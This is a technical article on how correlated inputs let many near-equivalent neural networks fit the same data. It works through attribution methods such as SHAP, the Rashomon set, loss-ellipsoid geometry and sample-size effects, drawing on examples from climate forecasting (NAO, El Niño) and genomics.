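# Correlated inputs and the variance of neural network explanations

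## What an explanation of one trained network claims

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Scientists often use explainable AI (XAI) methods to find out which inputs a prediction depends on. These methods usually assign one number to each input. When inputs are correlated, meaning that they rise and fall together, many different functions fit the examples almost equally well, and each training run arrives at one of them. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce networks that make similar predictions but have different explanations, each accurate for its own network.

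Seasonal climate prediction is a typical setting. The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a see-saw of air pressure over the North Atlantic that shapes Europe's winter weather. In *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature*, Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional neural network, a type built for images, to predict the NAO index for November and December. The network takes three maps of sea surface temperature, from one, two and three months earlier, each with 85 × 360 grid cells, and outputs a single number. On years outside the training data, its predictions correlate at 0.50 with the observed monthly index, compared with 0.44 for a linear version of the same network. Provenzano and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds because they also used the held-out year to decide when to stop training.

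They then made heatmaps of the influential ocean regions, averaged over nine positive and nine negative NAO years that the network had predicted well. The heatmaps highlight the equatorial Pacific, where El Niño occurs, and parts of the North Pacific and North Atlantic. They highlight little of the Indian Ocean beyond a patch off Sumatra, although other recent studies identify that ocean as a major influence on the early-winter NAO.

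A reader can conclude from such a map that the network used a particular patch of ocean, and also that this patch drives the climate. The paper concludes both that the tropical Pacific has the strongest impact on the network's choices and that the maps offer "insights into the drivers of NAO variability". But the statistics behind the maps describe only the network. The significance test compares each cell's mean score with the 90th percentile of the whole map, so a significant cell is one to which the trained networks respond strongly and consistently.

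For El Niño, the heatmap agrees with earlier physics, which provides most of the support for the causal claim. The Indian Ocean result is harder to interpret. The Indian Ocean may matter less than others think. It may also matter, but the network could have picked up the same information from the Pacific, since the two oceans do not vary independently. Or 84 years may hold too few strong Indian Ocean events to learn from, which Provenzano and colleagues suspect is why their network missed the winter of 2019/20. The heatmap alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

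### Who needs which claim

Some users need only the claim about the network. *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, a conference poster by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier of wolves and huskies that relies on the snow in the background. An engineer debugging the classifier wants to find that out. An applicant refused a loan by a bank's model also needs only the claim about the model, because the model makes the decision. Someone deciding whether to trust a network before deployment also needs knowledge of the subject. The explanation reveals that the classifier relies on snow, but the user judges that snow is a bad reason from what they already know about wolves.

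Researchers who use explanations for scientific discovery need the claim about the world. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) proposed that the interpretation of a network, rather than its output, could be the scientific objective, and first tried the idea on familiar El Niño patterns. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) noted that computer scientists usually make heatmaps to debug networks and build trust in them, whereas its own aim was to understand the physical mechanisms that make surface temperatures predictable.

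One can test whether a network uses a patch by changing the patch in the input and running the network again, but testing whether the patch drives the climate requires changing the ocean or a trusted simulation of it. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, could use a simulation because they trained their networks on output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified model of the tropical Pacific. Their explanation of one El Niño forecast highlights the depth of the warm surface layer along the equator, as established theory would predict, and also a lobe in the southeastern Pacific. When they nudged the simulated ocean along this pattern, a strong event generally followed ten months later. This is much better evidence than a heatmap, but only about the simulated ocean, and they warn that the lobe may be specific to the Zebiak–Cane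 model. Because they nudged the whole pattern at once, the experiment also does not show how much each part contributes.

### What the methods compute

Correlation here means the covariance of two inputs divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Neighbouring cells on a temperature map typically have a correlation close to 1, and distant regions can also be correlated. An attribution is a number assigned to each input feature for its contribution to one prediction. A heatmap displays the attributions on the input grid.

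Hui and colleagues give the example of the function f = x₁ − x₂, which is simple enough to work through by hand. At the input (1, −1), f equals 2.

The Gradient method reports the partial derivatives, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. Here they are (1, −1). They do not take into account how far the inputs are from normal.

Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. The result is (1, 1), and for this function the two numbers add up to the prediction. For the NAO heatmaps, Provenzano and colleagues use an unsigned version, multiplying absolute gradients by absolute temperature anomalies.

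SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as players, adds them one at a time, and gives each the average change in the expected output when it is added, over all possible orders. For a linear function with weights βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the most common version gives feature i the value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) starts from this formula. With means of zero, the formula again gives (1, 1).

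Raising two inputs together may not raise the output, even if both have positive attributions. Hui and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ leaves f at 2.

SHAP's "expected output" also depends on a choice that is easy to miss, which is how to fill in the features that have not yet been added. There are two main rules. Interventional SHAP fills them in without regard to the features already present, while conditional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call observational, uses values that usually occur with those features. The rules agree when inputs are independent but can differ widely when inputs are correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes this choice as often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already shown that the uniqueness theorem for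 Shapley values does not single out one explanation of a given model.

### Two kinds of harm

*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which correlation undermines an explanation. The method may describe the network incorrectly, or it may correctly describe a network that has learned one of many available solutions.

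Misdescription is a failure of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes its network. Many methods change one feature and hold the rest fixed. If the feature is a single ocean cell, its new value no longer fits its neighbours, and the network has to process a map that no ocean would produce. The poster by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues reports a severe example from FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog. They shuffled parts of the input and recorded the loss of skill. When they shuffled the whole profile of the lower atmosphere at once, the profile accounted for about 20% of the skill. When they shuffled small blocks of 8 × 8 cells inside it, the same profile seemed unnecessary. They interpret this to mean that small disturbances leave the large-scale pattern intact and so barely affect the network's output.

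A plausible heatmap does not prove that a network relied on the features it highlights. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, which makes sense to a person even if the network relied on something else. They therefore built a test in which they wrote the function that produces the target from the inputs. Because they knew this function, which nobody knows in practice, they also knew the true attribution of every input.

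The other harm can arise even when the explanation method is not faulty. The poster has a toy example of this, reduced here to the two inputs that matter. Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁, both average zero, and the target is 0.25x₁. The true driver, meaning the feature that enters the data-generating function, is x₁. The table shows four functions that predict the target perfectly, with their attributions at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4. The first three functions come from the poster, and the fourth is a more extreme case added here. The Gradient and SHAP values follow from the definitions above.

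| Learned function | Gradient | Input × Gradient and interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x₁ | (0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0.125x₂ | (0, 0.125) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0.125x₁ + 0.0625x₂ | (0.125, 0.0625) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 10.25x₁ − 5x₂ | (10.25, −5) | (20.5, −20) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Any weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 0.25 would work equally well, so the table could have infinitely many rows. Each entry in the third column correctly describes its function. In the second row, x₁ gets zero attribution even though it is the true driver. In the last row, both inputs get very large attributions that nearly cancel, and a heatmap without signs would show two very bright cells.

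Even a perfect explanation method would give different explanations for networks that compute different functions. The first two functions agree on every input that the data can contain, but at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 the first returns 0.5 and the second returns 0. A method that faithfully describes what each network does with each input has to report that difference. A held-out test set with the same correlations as the training set cannot distinguish the four functions, because all of them pass it. Choosing between them requires either data in which x₁ and x₂ do not move together or knowledge of the process that generated the data. Without either, one can still report the combined attribution of x₁ and x₂, which is 0.5 in every row.

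Both harms can occur in one study, where they are hard to tell apart. Krell and colleagues trace most of the variation in their synthetic experiment to networks that had learned different functions.

### Near-equivalent solutions and the Rashomon effect

Real inputs are rarely correlated perfectly, so the competing functions differ a little in how well they fit. That calls for a tolerance. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, give the standard definition. Let F be a class of models, L the loss (the measure of error) and f* the best model in the class. The set contains every f in F with

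L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε, the tolerance, is the extra loss that a function may have and still count. Its members are the near-equivalent solutions, and the literature calls the whole the Rashomon set. Membership depends on the chosen tolerance. The NAO network has a normalised error of 0.88 and its linear counterpart 0.92. If 0.88 is the best available, a tolerance of 0.05 admits both and a tolerance of 0.01 excludes the linear one.

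A training run produces one network from a set of near-equivalent ones. The result can depend on the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. The spread of explanations is how much accurate explanations differ across these networks. Krell and colleagues refer to the "inherent variance" of possible explanations.

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses tell incompatible stories about the same crime. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pointed out that 30 candidate variables allow about 140,000 five-variable linear regressions, and that many of them will generally fit within 1% of the best. No variable appears in all three of his example equations, and only x₈ appears in two, with weights of −0.6 and −13.2. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data,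 with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, each of which "gave a different picture".

Breiman was criticizing statisticians who fitted a regression, checked that it passed the usual tests and inferred nature's mechanism from the coefficients. Anyone who infers a mechanism from a heatmap does the same thing with a larger model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the consequence that a modeller with many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data. Krell and colleagues connect this problem to correlated inputs, which Breiman's examples do not single out. They expect stronger correlation to bring more varied relationships into the set of equally good models.

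### True to the model or true to the data

For SHAP, Chen and colleagues choose the method according to which of the two claims is being made. To explain the model itself, they recommend interventional SHAP, which is "true to the model". To test it, they fitted a model of default risk to a loan dataset, then reset each applicant's features to the average one by one, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Conditional SHAP can also credit features that aren't inputs to the model. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, it still gave body mass index some of the credit.

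Chen and colleagues count the same behaviour as an advantage when the goal is to understand the natural mechanism, and call it "true to the data". They took expression data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. Interventional SHAP did about as well when applied to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, and this took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

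Some researchers don't accept that the choice depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favor the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version evaluates the model at points where there are no data.

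The last column of the table supports part of each position. Conditional SHAP returns the same answer for all four functions, so the explanations don't vary here, which is an improvement over a method whose answer changes with the seed. But it gives half the credit to x₂, which does nothing. Sharing credit this way was useful in the gene experiment because the aim was to rank candidates for further testing, and a true gene that the Lasso had dropped could still appear in the ranking. Applied to the NAO, the same approach would move some of the Pacific's credit to the Indian Ocean, to the extent that the two vary together, and we still wouldn't know which of them drives the pressure over the Atlantic.

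## Measuring how many solutions correlated inputs leave open

For linear functions and squared error, one can calculate without any training how much freedom correlated inputs leave in the choice of solution, using only the covariances of the inputs. Nonlinear functions require more work, and only part of the result carries over to real networks.

### What a change of weights costs

Take inputs x with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the table of covariances between all pairs of inputs. A linear function predicts the target y as wᵀx, the sum of each input times its weight. Its loss is the average squared error, L(w) = E[(y − wᵀx)²]. Let w* be the best weights and change them by δ. Expanding the square gives

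L(w* + δ) = L(w*) − 2δᵀE[x(y − w*ᵀx)] + δᵀΣδ

The middle term is zero. If the remaining error still correlated with some input, adjusting that input's weight would lower the loss, and w* wouldn't be the best. The change therefore costs exactly δᵀΣδ, and the near-equivalent solutions are the weights for which

δᵀΣδ ≤ ε

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along the i-th one. A step of length a from w* in that direction increases the loss by λᵢa², so it stays within the tolerance ε if a is at most √(ε/λᵢ). The near-equivalent solutions therefore fill an ellipsoid centred on w* that extends √(ε/λᵢ) from its centre along the i-th eigenvector. With D inputs, its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2)/√det Σ, because det Σ is the product of the eigenvalues.

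A small eigenvalue marks a flat direction, in which the weights can change a lot while hardly changing the loss. In the toy example by Krell and colleagues, changing the two weights by any multiple of (2, −1) does not change the loss at all, so the ellipse becomes an infinitely long strip.

If ε is a fixed amount of loss, the target y determines where the ellipsoid lies but not its size or shape, because y does not appear in δᵀΣδ (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*). Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, instead set the tolerance as a fraction of the best loss, so a function counts if L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L(f*). Under their definition, a noisy target leaves more solutions open than a clean one, and if some function fits the target perfectly, only perfect fits count.

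### Two correlated features

Let x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1 + ρ, for the direction (1, 1) in which both weights rise together, and 1 − ρ, for the direction (1, −1) in which one rises as the other falls. As ρ approaches 1, the loss becomes flat along the second direction, because moving along it adds a multiple of x₁ − x₂ to the prediction, and that difference is nearly always close to zero.

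With no correlation, the ellipse is a circle of radius √ε. At ρ = 0.99 the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the semi-axes are 0.71√ε and 10√ε. The area is only about 7 times as large (1/√(1 − ρ²)) because one axis shrinks as the other grows. The long axis grows fastest as ρ approaches 1. It is 3.2 times its original length at ρ = 0.9 and 32 times at ρ = 0.999.

Now suppose that y = x₁, so the best weights are (1, 0). The table gives three alternative functions at ρ = 0.99. R² is the share of the target's variance that a function explains. The last two columns show what Dong and Rudin call model reliance, which is how much the loss rises when one feature is replaced by an independent draw from the same distribution.

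| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | R² | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.995 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| (2, −1) | 0.98 | 7.96 | 1.98 |

All four functions fall within a tolerance of 0.02. The one in the third row does not use the true driver at all, yet it explains 98% of the variance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 review, warns that in practice researchers who select features by their attributions can keep a model's skill without capturing the correct mechanism, particularly if the features they keep are correlated with those they discard.

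The reliances vary even more than the weights. In this example, each reliance is roughly twice the square of the feature's weight, so sharing the weight equally halves the total reliance, and the opposing weights in the last row quadruple the reliance on x₁. Dong and Rudin prove that for linear functions of uncorrelated features, the reliances of all near-equivalent solutions form an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. With correlated features, the reliance also depends on products of different weights, and the set is no longer an ellipsoid. A feature can then matter only in functions where the feature correlated with it does not.

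A noisy target makes the swap between x₁ and x₂ much harder to notice. Suppose x₁ explains only a quarter of the variance of y, so that predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.50, as they do for the NAO network. Using x₂ instead would lower that correlation to 0.495. Nobody could detect that difference with few samples, so the amount of data sets a practical lower limit on ε.

### Many correlated features

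If D features all have variance 1 and the same positive pairwise correlation ρ, Σ has one large eigenvalue, 1 + (D − 1)ρ, in the direction that raises all weights equally. The other D − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − ρ. Any change that keeps the sum of the weights constant lies in these D − 1 flat directions. Ten features at ρ = 0.99 have nine flat directions, and the volume of the ellipsoid is about 300 million times what it would be without correlation.

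The volume is so large because there are many ways to distribute the weight among the features, not because any one weight has become hundreds of millions of times less certain. The weight of feature j can move by at most √(ε(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) from its best value in either direction. For standardised features, (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the variance inflation factor (VIF), the factor by which correlation with the other inputs multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient. Correlation therefore widens the range of a single weight by the square root of the VIF. At ρ = 0.99, this is a factor of 7.1 with two features and 9.5 with ten, and it stays below 10 however many features are added.

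Real correlation matrices are less regular, but anyone can compute their eigenvalues and eigenvectors before training. The first step is to divide each input by its standard deviation, because the eigenvalues depend on the units. (Dong and Rudin show that such rescaling changes the weights but not a model's reliance on a feature.) If the target also has variance 1, λa² is the loss in R². With a tolerance of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.01 then allows a change of length 1, which is as large as the weight of a single feature that explains the whole target. The entries of the eigenvector show which features can exchange weight, and in what proportions.

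Checking pairs for high correlation can miss redundancy among three or more features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.7 with x₃. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 − 0.7√2, or about 0.01, the same as for a pair correlated at 0.99. This happens because x₃ is almost exactly (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so a function can replace x₃ with the other two.

Climate scientists already compute these eigenvectors, which they call empirical orthogonal functions, but they usually keep those with the largest eigenvalues and discard the rest. The discarded ones matter here. On a map of sea surface temperature, they tend to be fine patterns in which neighbouring cells have opposite signs, because neighbouring cells rarely differ much in temperature. The fine detail of a heatmap should therefore be less certain than the total over a region.

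The NAO network's input maps contain 91,800 values. If each of the 84 years supplies two samples, one for November and one for December, the sample correlation matrix has at most 167 nonzero eigenvalues. The training data then do not vary at all in more than 91,000 directions, some because the ocean never varies in that way and others only because the record is short. The matrix alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

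Semenova and colleagues suggest a calculation that doesn't use eigenvectors. One chooses a rival solution, lets δ be its difference from the best weights, and computes the tolerance that would admit it. For example, to test whether the Indian Ocean could stand in for the Pacific in a linear model of the NAO, one would move the Pacific's weight to the Indian Ocean and compute the tolerance this change requires.

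### The ridge regression formula

Semenova and colleagues derive the volume for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error. For a data matrix X with n samples and D features, ridge regression minimises (Xw − y)ᵀ(Xw − y) + C·wᵀw, where C sets the strength of the penalty. The same expansion as before gives an ellipsoid around the best weights, and its volume is

V = [π^(D/2) θ^(D/2) / Γ(D/2 + 1)] × ∏ᵢ 1/√(σᵢ² + C)

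Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the σᵢ are the singular values of X. This loss sums over samples instead of averaging, so its tolerance is θ = nε. For centred inputs σᵢ² = nλᵢ, so when C = 0 the factors of n cancel and the formula reduces to the earlier result.

The penalty keeps the volume finite even when one feature is an exact copy of another, since no semi-axis can exceed √(θ/C). For two features at ρ = 0.99, a penalty of C = 0.01n shortens the long semi-axis from 10√ε to 7.1√ε. But the tolerance now applies to the loss including the penalty, so some functions are excluded only because their weights are larger, even though they predict as well as those that remain. The penalty favors some solutions over others without adding information about which is true.

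Semenova and colleagues also remark that with C = 1, adding linearly dependent features leaves the volume unchanged. This isn't quite right, because the factor in front of the product changes with D, and a copied feature raises one of the existing singular values. The comparison has little meaning anyway, because adding a third feature to a model with two means comparing an area with a volume.

### Nonlinear effects are harder to swap

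A network can compute a nonlinear function of x₁, and x₂ may be a poor substitute for that function even if it is a good substitute for x₁ itself. For Gaussian inputs, we can calculate exactly how poor a substitute x₂ is for the nonlinear function.

Hermite polynomials split a function of one Gaussian variable into uncorrelated components of increasing degree. The first three are H₁ = x, H₂ = x² − 1 and H₃ = x³ − 3x. All of them follow from the identity

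exp(tx − t²/2) = Σₖ tᵏHₖ(x)/k!

We can write this once for x₁ with s in place of t, and once for x₂ with t. Multiplying the two and averaging over Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ gives exp(ρst), which is Σₖ ρᵏ(st)ᵏ/k!. Matching the powers of s and t shows that components of different degree are uncorrelated, and that E[Hₖ(x₁)Hₖ(x₂)] = k!ρᵏ. Since Hₖ has variance k!, the degree-k components of x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρᵏ.

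If the target is the degree-k component of x₁, the best function of x₂ alone reaches an R² of ρ²ᵏ. The eigenvalue of the flat direction rises from 1 − ρ to 1 − ρᵏ, which is about k times as large when ρ is close to 1.

| Degree k | R² from x₂ alone, ρ = 0.9 | R² from x₂ alone, ρ = 0.99 | Long axis at ρ = 0.99, relative to ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 7.1 |
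| 5 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 3.2 |

A threshold function has components of many degrees. If the target depends only on whether x₁ is above or below normal, then at ρ = 0.99 the twin is on the opposite side from x₁ in 4.5% of samples, so the signs of their deviations from normal have a correlation of 0.91.

For a sum of separate functions of each feature, the loss splits by degree. Raising every entry of the correlation matrix to the k-th power and recomputing the eigenvalues gives the flat directions for degree k. In the example with correlations of 0, 0.7 and 0.7, the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 0.31 at degree 2, so the flat direction is gone. It returns if the function may also contain products of features. Since x₃ is almost (x₁ + x₂)/√2, its square contains the product x₁x₂, and a function that can use this product can also replace x₃². Networks can learn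 products, so this calculation may understate how many solutions are open to them. For inputs that are far from Gaussian, such as daily rainfall, the correlations shrink with degree at different rates.

The rule helps to interpret an experiment by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They drew 1,000 points with four Gaussian features, of which the first two had a correlation of 0.75, and built the target from

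−8cos(x₁ − x₂)cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃

plus a little noise. The fourth feature had no effect. They trained five small networks, whose typical test errors lay between 0.47 and 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 for the target. At one input where x₁ and x₂ have equal values and play identical roles, four of the networks gave x₂ a larger SHAP attribution than x₁. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed the order.

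Most of the disagreement probably comes from imperfect fits rather than from the correlation between the inputs, since the networks' errors were several times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. The product of cosines equals −4cos 2x₁ − 4cos 2x₂, and by the Hermite rule cos 2x₁ and cos 2x₂ have a correlation of only 0.34. The correlation between the inputs therefore lengthens the flat direction between these two effects by about 24%, whereas for linear effects it would have doubled the length.

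### What carries over to networks

In a neural network, the flat directions still limit how much a change in the weights can raise the error. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If we add c to one unit's weight on x₁ and subtract c from its weight on x₂, the weighted sum changes by c(x₁ − x₂), which at ρ = 0.99 has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.14|c|. The unit's output can't change by more than its sum does, so if the unit feeds into the prediction with weight a, the network's root-mean-square error rises by at most 0.14|ac|. But wherever the unit is active, the gradient with respect to x₁ changes by ac and the gradient with respect to x₂ changes by −ac.

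This argument also holds for non-Gaussian inputs. It is consistent with the Hermite result, because a sharply curved function requires large weights, and moving large weights from one feature to the other increases the loss more than moving small ones.

Near-equivalent solutions form a single ellipsoid for linear functions, but not for neural networks. Any point between two near-equivalent linear solutions is also near-equivalent, whereas averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network, because the hidden units of one need not correspond to those of the other. Semenova and colleagues therefore allow the set to consist of separate regions around different minima of the loss. Averaging the networks' predictions instead gives a squared error no higher than the average of their squared errors. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks whose averaged predictions had a test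 error of 0.42, lower than that of any individual network.

The eigenvalues of the input correlations show where a network can vary, but they don't give the size of its set of near-equivalent solutions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists characterising that set as one of ten open challenges for the field.

### What counts as a different solution

Infinitely many weights fit inside any ellipsoid, so "the number of solutions" needs a definition. The most important choice is whether to count weights, functions or predictions, because the three give very different answers.

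Counting different sets of weights overstates the number of solutions that matter for explanations, because many sets compute the same function. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10, including its constant term, and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 doesn't change the function. Neither does reordering the units of a hidden layer, and a layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. All these networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same gradients and SHAP values and count as one solution. Semenova and colleagues warn that a change of parameters can artificially inflate or deflate the volume, and they assume a parametrisation in which similar weights mean similar functions.

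For classification, they also offer a count based on predictions, the pattern Rashomon ratio. It treats two models as the same if they classify every data point the same way, and divides the number of classification patterns that good models produce by the number that all models in the class produce. This solves the problem of duplicate weights, but it also merges models that many explanation methods explain differently. For example, models that use different copies of the same feature produce the same pattern. Conditional SHAP explains these models identically, but the Gradient method and interventional SHAP do not.

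The pattern ratio also becomes uninformative for very flexible models. Semenova and colleagues prove that as the model class grows, the ratio approaches a value that depends only on the tolerance and the number of data points. With 100 points and a tolerance of 5%, this value is about 6 × 10⁻²³ for any inputs, however strongly correlated.

### Volume, ratio and number of trained models

Once the unit is clear, volume is a reasonable measure for comparing linear problems with the same number of features and the same tolerance. To compare different classes of models, Semenova and colleagues introduce the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the near-equivalent set divided by the volume of the hypothesis space (all the models under consideration). This is the probability that a model drawn at random from that space is good enough. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of hypothesis space,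 since adding many useless models lowers it without removing any solutions.

They estimated the ratio for decision trees of depth seven on 38 classification datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points of error. Completely random trees are almost never accurate, so they drew trees with random splits, labelled the leaves from the training data, and then corrected the estimate because the labels weren't random. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They counted a ratio of around 10⁻³⁷ percent as large and one of 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less as small.

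In one experiment, they took a breast cancer dataset with about six important features and added either features of pure noise or copies of important features. Noise lowered the ratio because it enlarged the hypothesis space while the set of good trees stayed about the same. Copies raised it because every good tree that splits on a copied feature now has versions that split on the copy. They say in passing in the main text that highly correlated features deflate the ratio, but this experiment suggests the opposite, at least for copies of useful features.

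The added trees make no new predictions on data where the copy is exact, so they are redundant for someone who only wants accurate predictions. But they make it hard to tell which feature matters, because each version relies on a different column of the data. A larger ratio can therefore mean that a problem is easier to predict but harder to explain.

Running several kinds of algorithm on the same data takes less computation, but it is a weak check. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms that Semenova and colleagues tried reached training accuracies within about 5% of one another. They also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios, so similar performance does not establish that many solutions exist.

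For networks, most researchers resort to training several and keeping those within the tolerance. The meaningful measure is how much explanations vary among the networks kept, because the number kept grows with the number of training runs. Laberge and colleagues caution that even this variation may understate the true range, because independent training runs may not reach every part of the set of near-equivalent models.

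For linear functions, the whole range can be computed instead. Because a linear function's SHAP values scale with its weights, the value for feature j can move by up to |xⱼ − μⱼ|√(ε(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) in either direction. In the example where y = x₁ and ρ = 0.99, a tolerance of ε = 0.02 allows the attribution of x₁ at one standard deviation above its mean to be anything from about 0 to about 2, even if a hundred training runs all end near 1.

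## How much training data it takes to tell the solutions apart

A training set can rule out a function only if that function fits the data noticeably worse than the best-fitting function. The number of samples needed depends on the noise in the target and the correlation between the inputs. For linear functions, a single formula relates sample size, noise and correlation.

### The effective sample size

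Suppose the target is y = w*ᵀx + e, where e is random noise with variance σ², independent of the inputs. A least-squares fit to n independent samples returns weights that miss w* by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, where each row of X is one sample. The covariance matrix of this error is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and with many more samples than features, XᵀX is close to nΣ. If the features have variance 1, the variance of the j-th weight is therefore about

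σ² · VIFⱼ / n

The variance inflation factor (VIF) of an input xⱼ is 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of xⱼ's variance that a linear function of the other inputs can predict. Only the unpredicted variance helps determine the weight of xⱼ, because the weights of the other inputs can compensate for the predicted part. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, each predicts about 98% of the other's variance. That leaves 2%, so the VIF is about 50.

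Dividing n by the VIF gives an effective sample size. At ρ = 0.99, 1,000 samples estimate a weight about as precisely as 20 samples of uncorrelated features. The table shows the effect for two features and σ² = 1. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in one weight, and the excess error is the average squared error that the fitted function adds to the unavoidable σ².

| Correlation ρ | VIF | Effective size of 1,000 samples | Standard error of a weight | Excess prediction error |
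|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.002 |

For a linear function, the interventional SHAP value of a feature one standard deviation above its mean equals its weight, so the fourth column also gives the standard error of that attribution. In the earlier example where x₃ is almost (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the VIF of x₃ is also 50.

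### Why a good test score does not settle the explanation

The last column of the table is constant because the excess prediction error is about σ²D/n regardless of the correlation. Along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, the fitted weights have variance σ²/(nλᵢ), and an error of size e in that direction adds λᵢe² to the prediction error. A smaller λᵢ therefore makes the weights less certain but reduces the effect of their errors on the predictions. These two effects cancel, so each of the D directions adds σ²/n.

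With 1,000 samples at ρ = 0.99, the standard error is 0.03 for the sum of the two weights and 0.45 for their difference. Predictions depend almost entirely on the sum. If the true weights are (1, 0), a fit of (0.55, 0.45) is two standard errors away and raises the expected squared error from 1 to just 1.004. A model can therefore score almost as well as possible on test data while splitting the credit almost evenly between an input that affects the output and one that doesn't.

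Cancer researchers met the same problem when predicting the course of breast cancer from short lists of genes. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, found that the same data could yield many equally predictive lists. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets into 1,372 samples and derived lists from separate subsets. With 300 samples, different lists predicted the same outcome for up to 94.61% of patients, but even with 600 samples, the lists shared only 16.56% of their genes on average. Correlation between genes is probably only part of why the lists differ, since a list with a fixed cutoff also changes when many genes are about equally informative.

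### How many samples separate x₁ from x₂

A more direct calculation compares two hypotheses, "x₁ drives y" and "x₂ drives y". The likelihood of a function is the probability density of the observed targets if that function were true. With Gaussian noise, each sample contributes −(y − f(x))²/(2σ²) to the logarithm of the likelihood, plus a constant. If y is really x₁ plus noise, using x₂ instead lowers the log-likelihood per sample by an average of

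E[(x₁ − x₂)²] / (2σ²) = (1 − ρ)/σ²

A total log-likelihood gap of 3 makes the data e³, or about 20, times as probable under the true function as under the alternative. With σ² = 1, reaching that gap takes 300 samples at ρ = 0.99 and 3,000 at ρ = 0.999.

These are averages, and a gap of 3 is modest evidence. The gap varies between datasets with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3), or about 2.4, so x₂ will fit better than x₁ in about 11% of datasets of that size. Lowering this to 1% requires an average gap of 10.8, or about 1,080 samples at ρ = 0.99. By the same arithmetic, the wrong function will score better on a test set of 100 samples about 24% of the time at ρ = 0.99.

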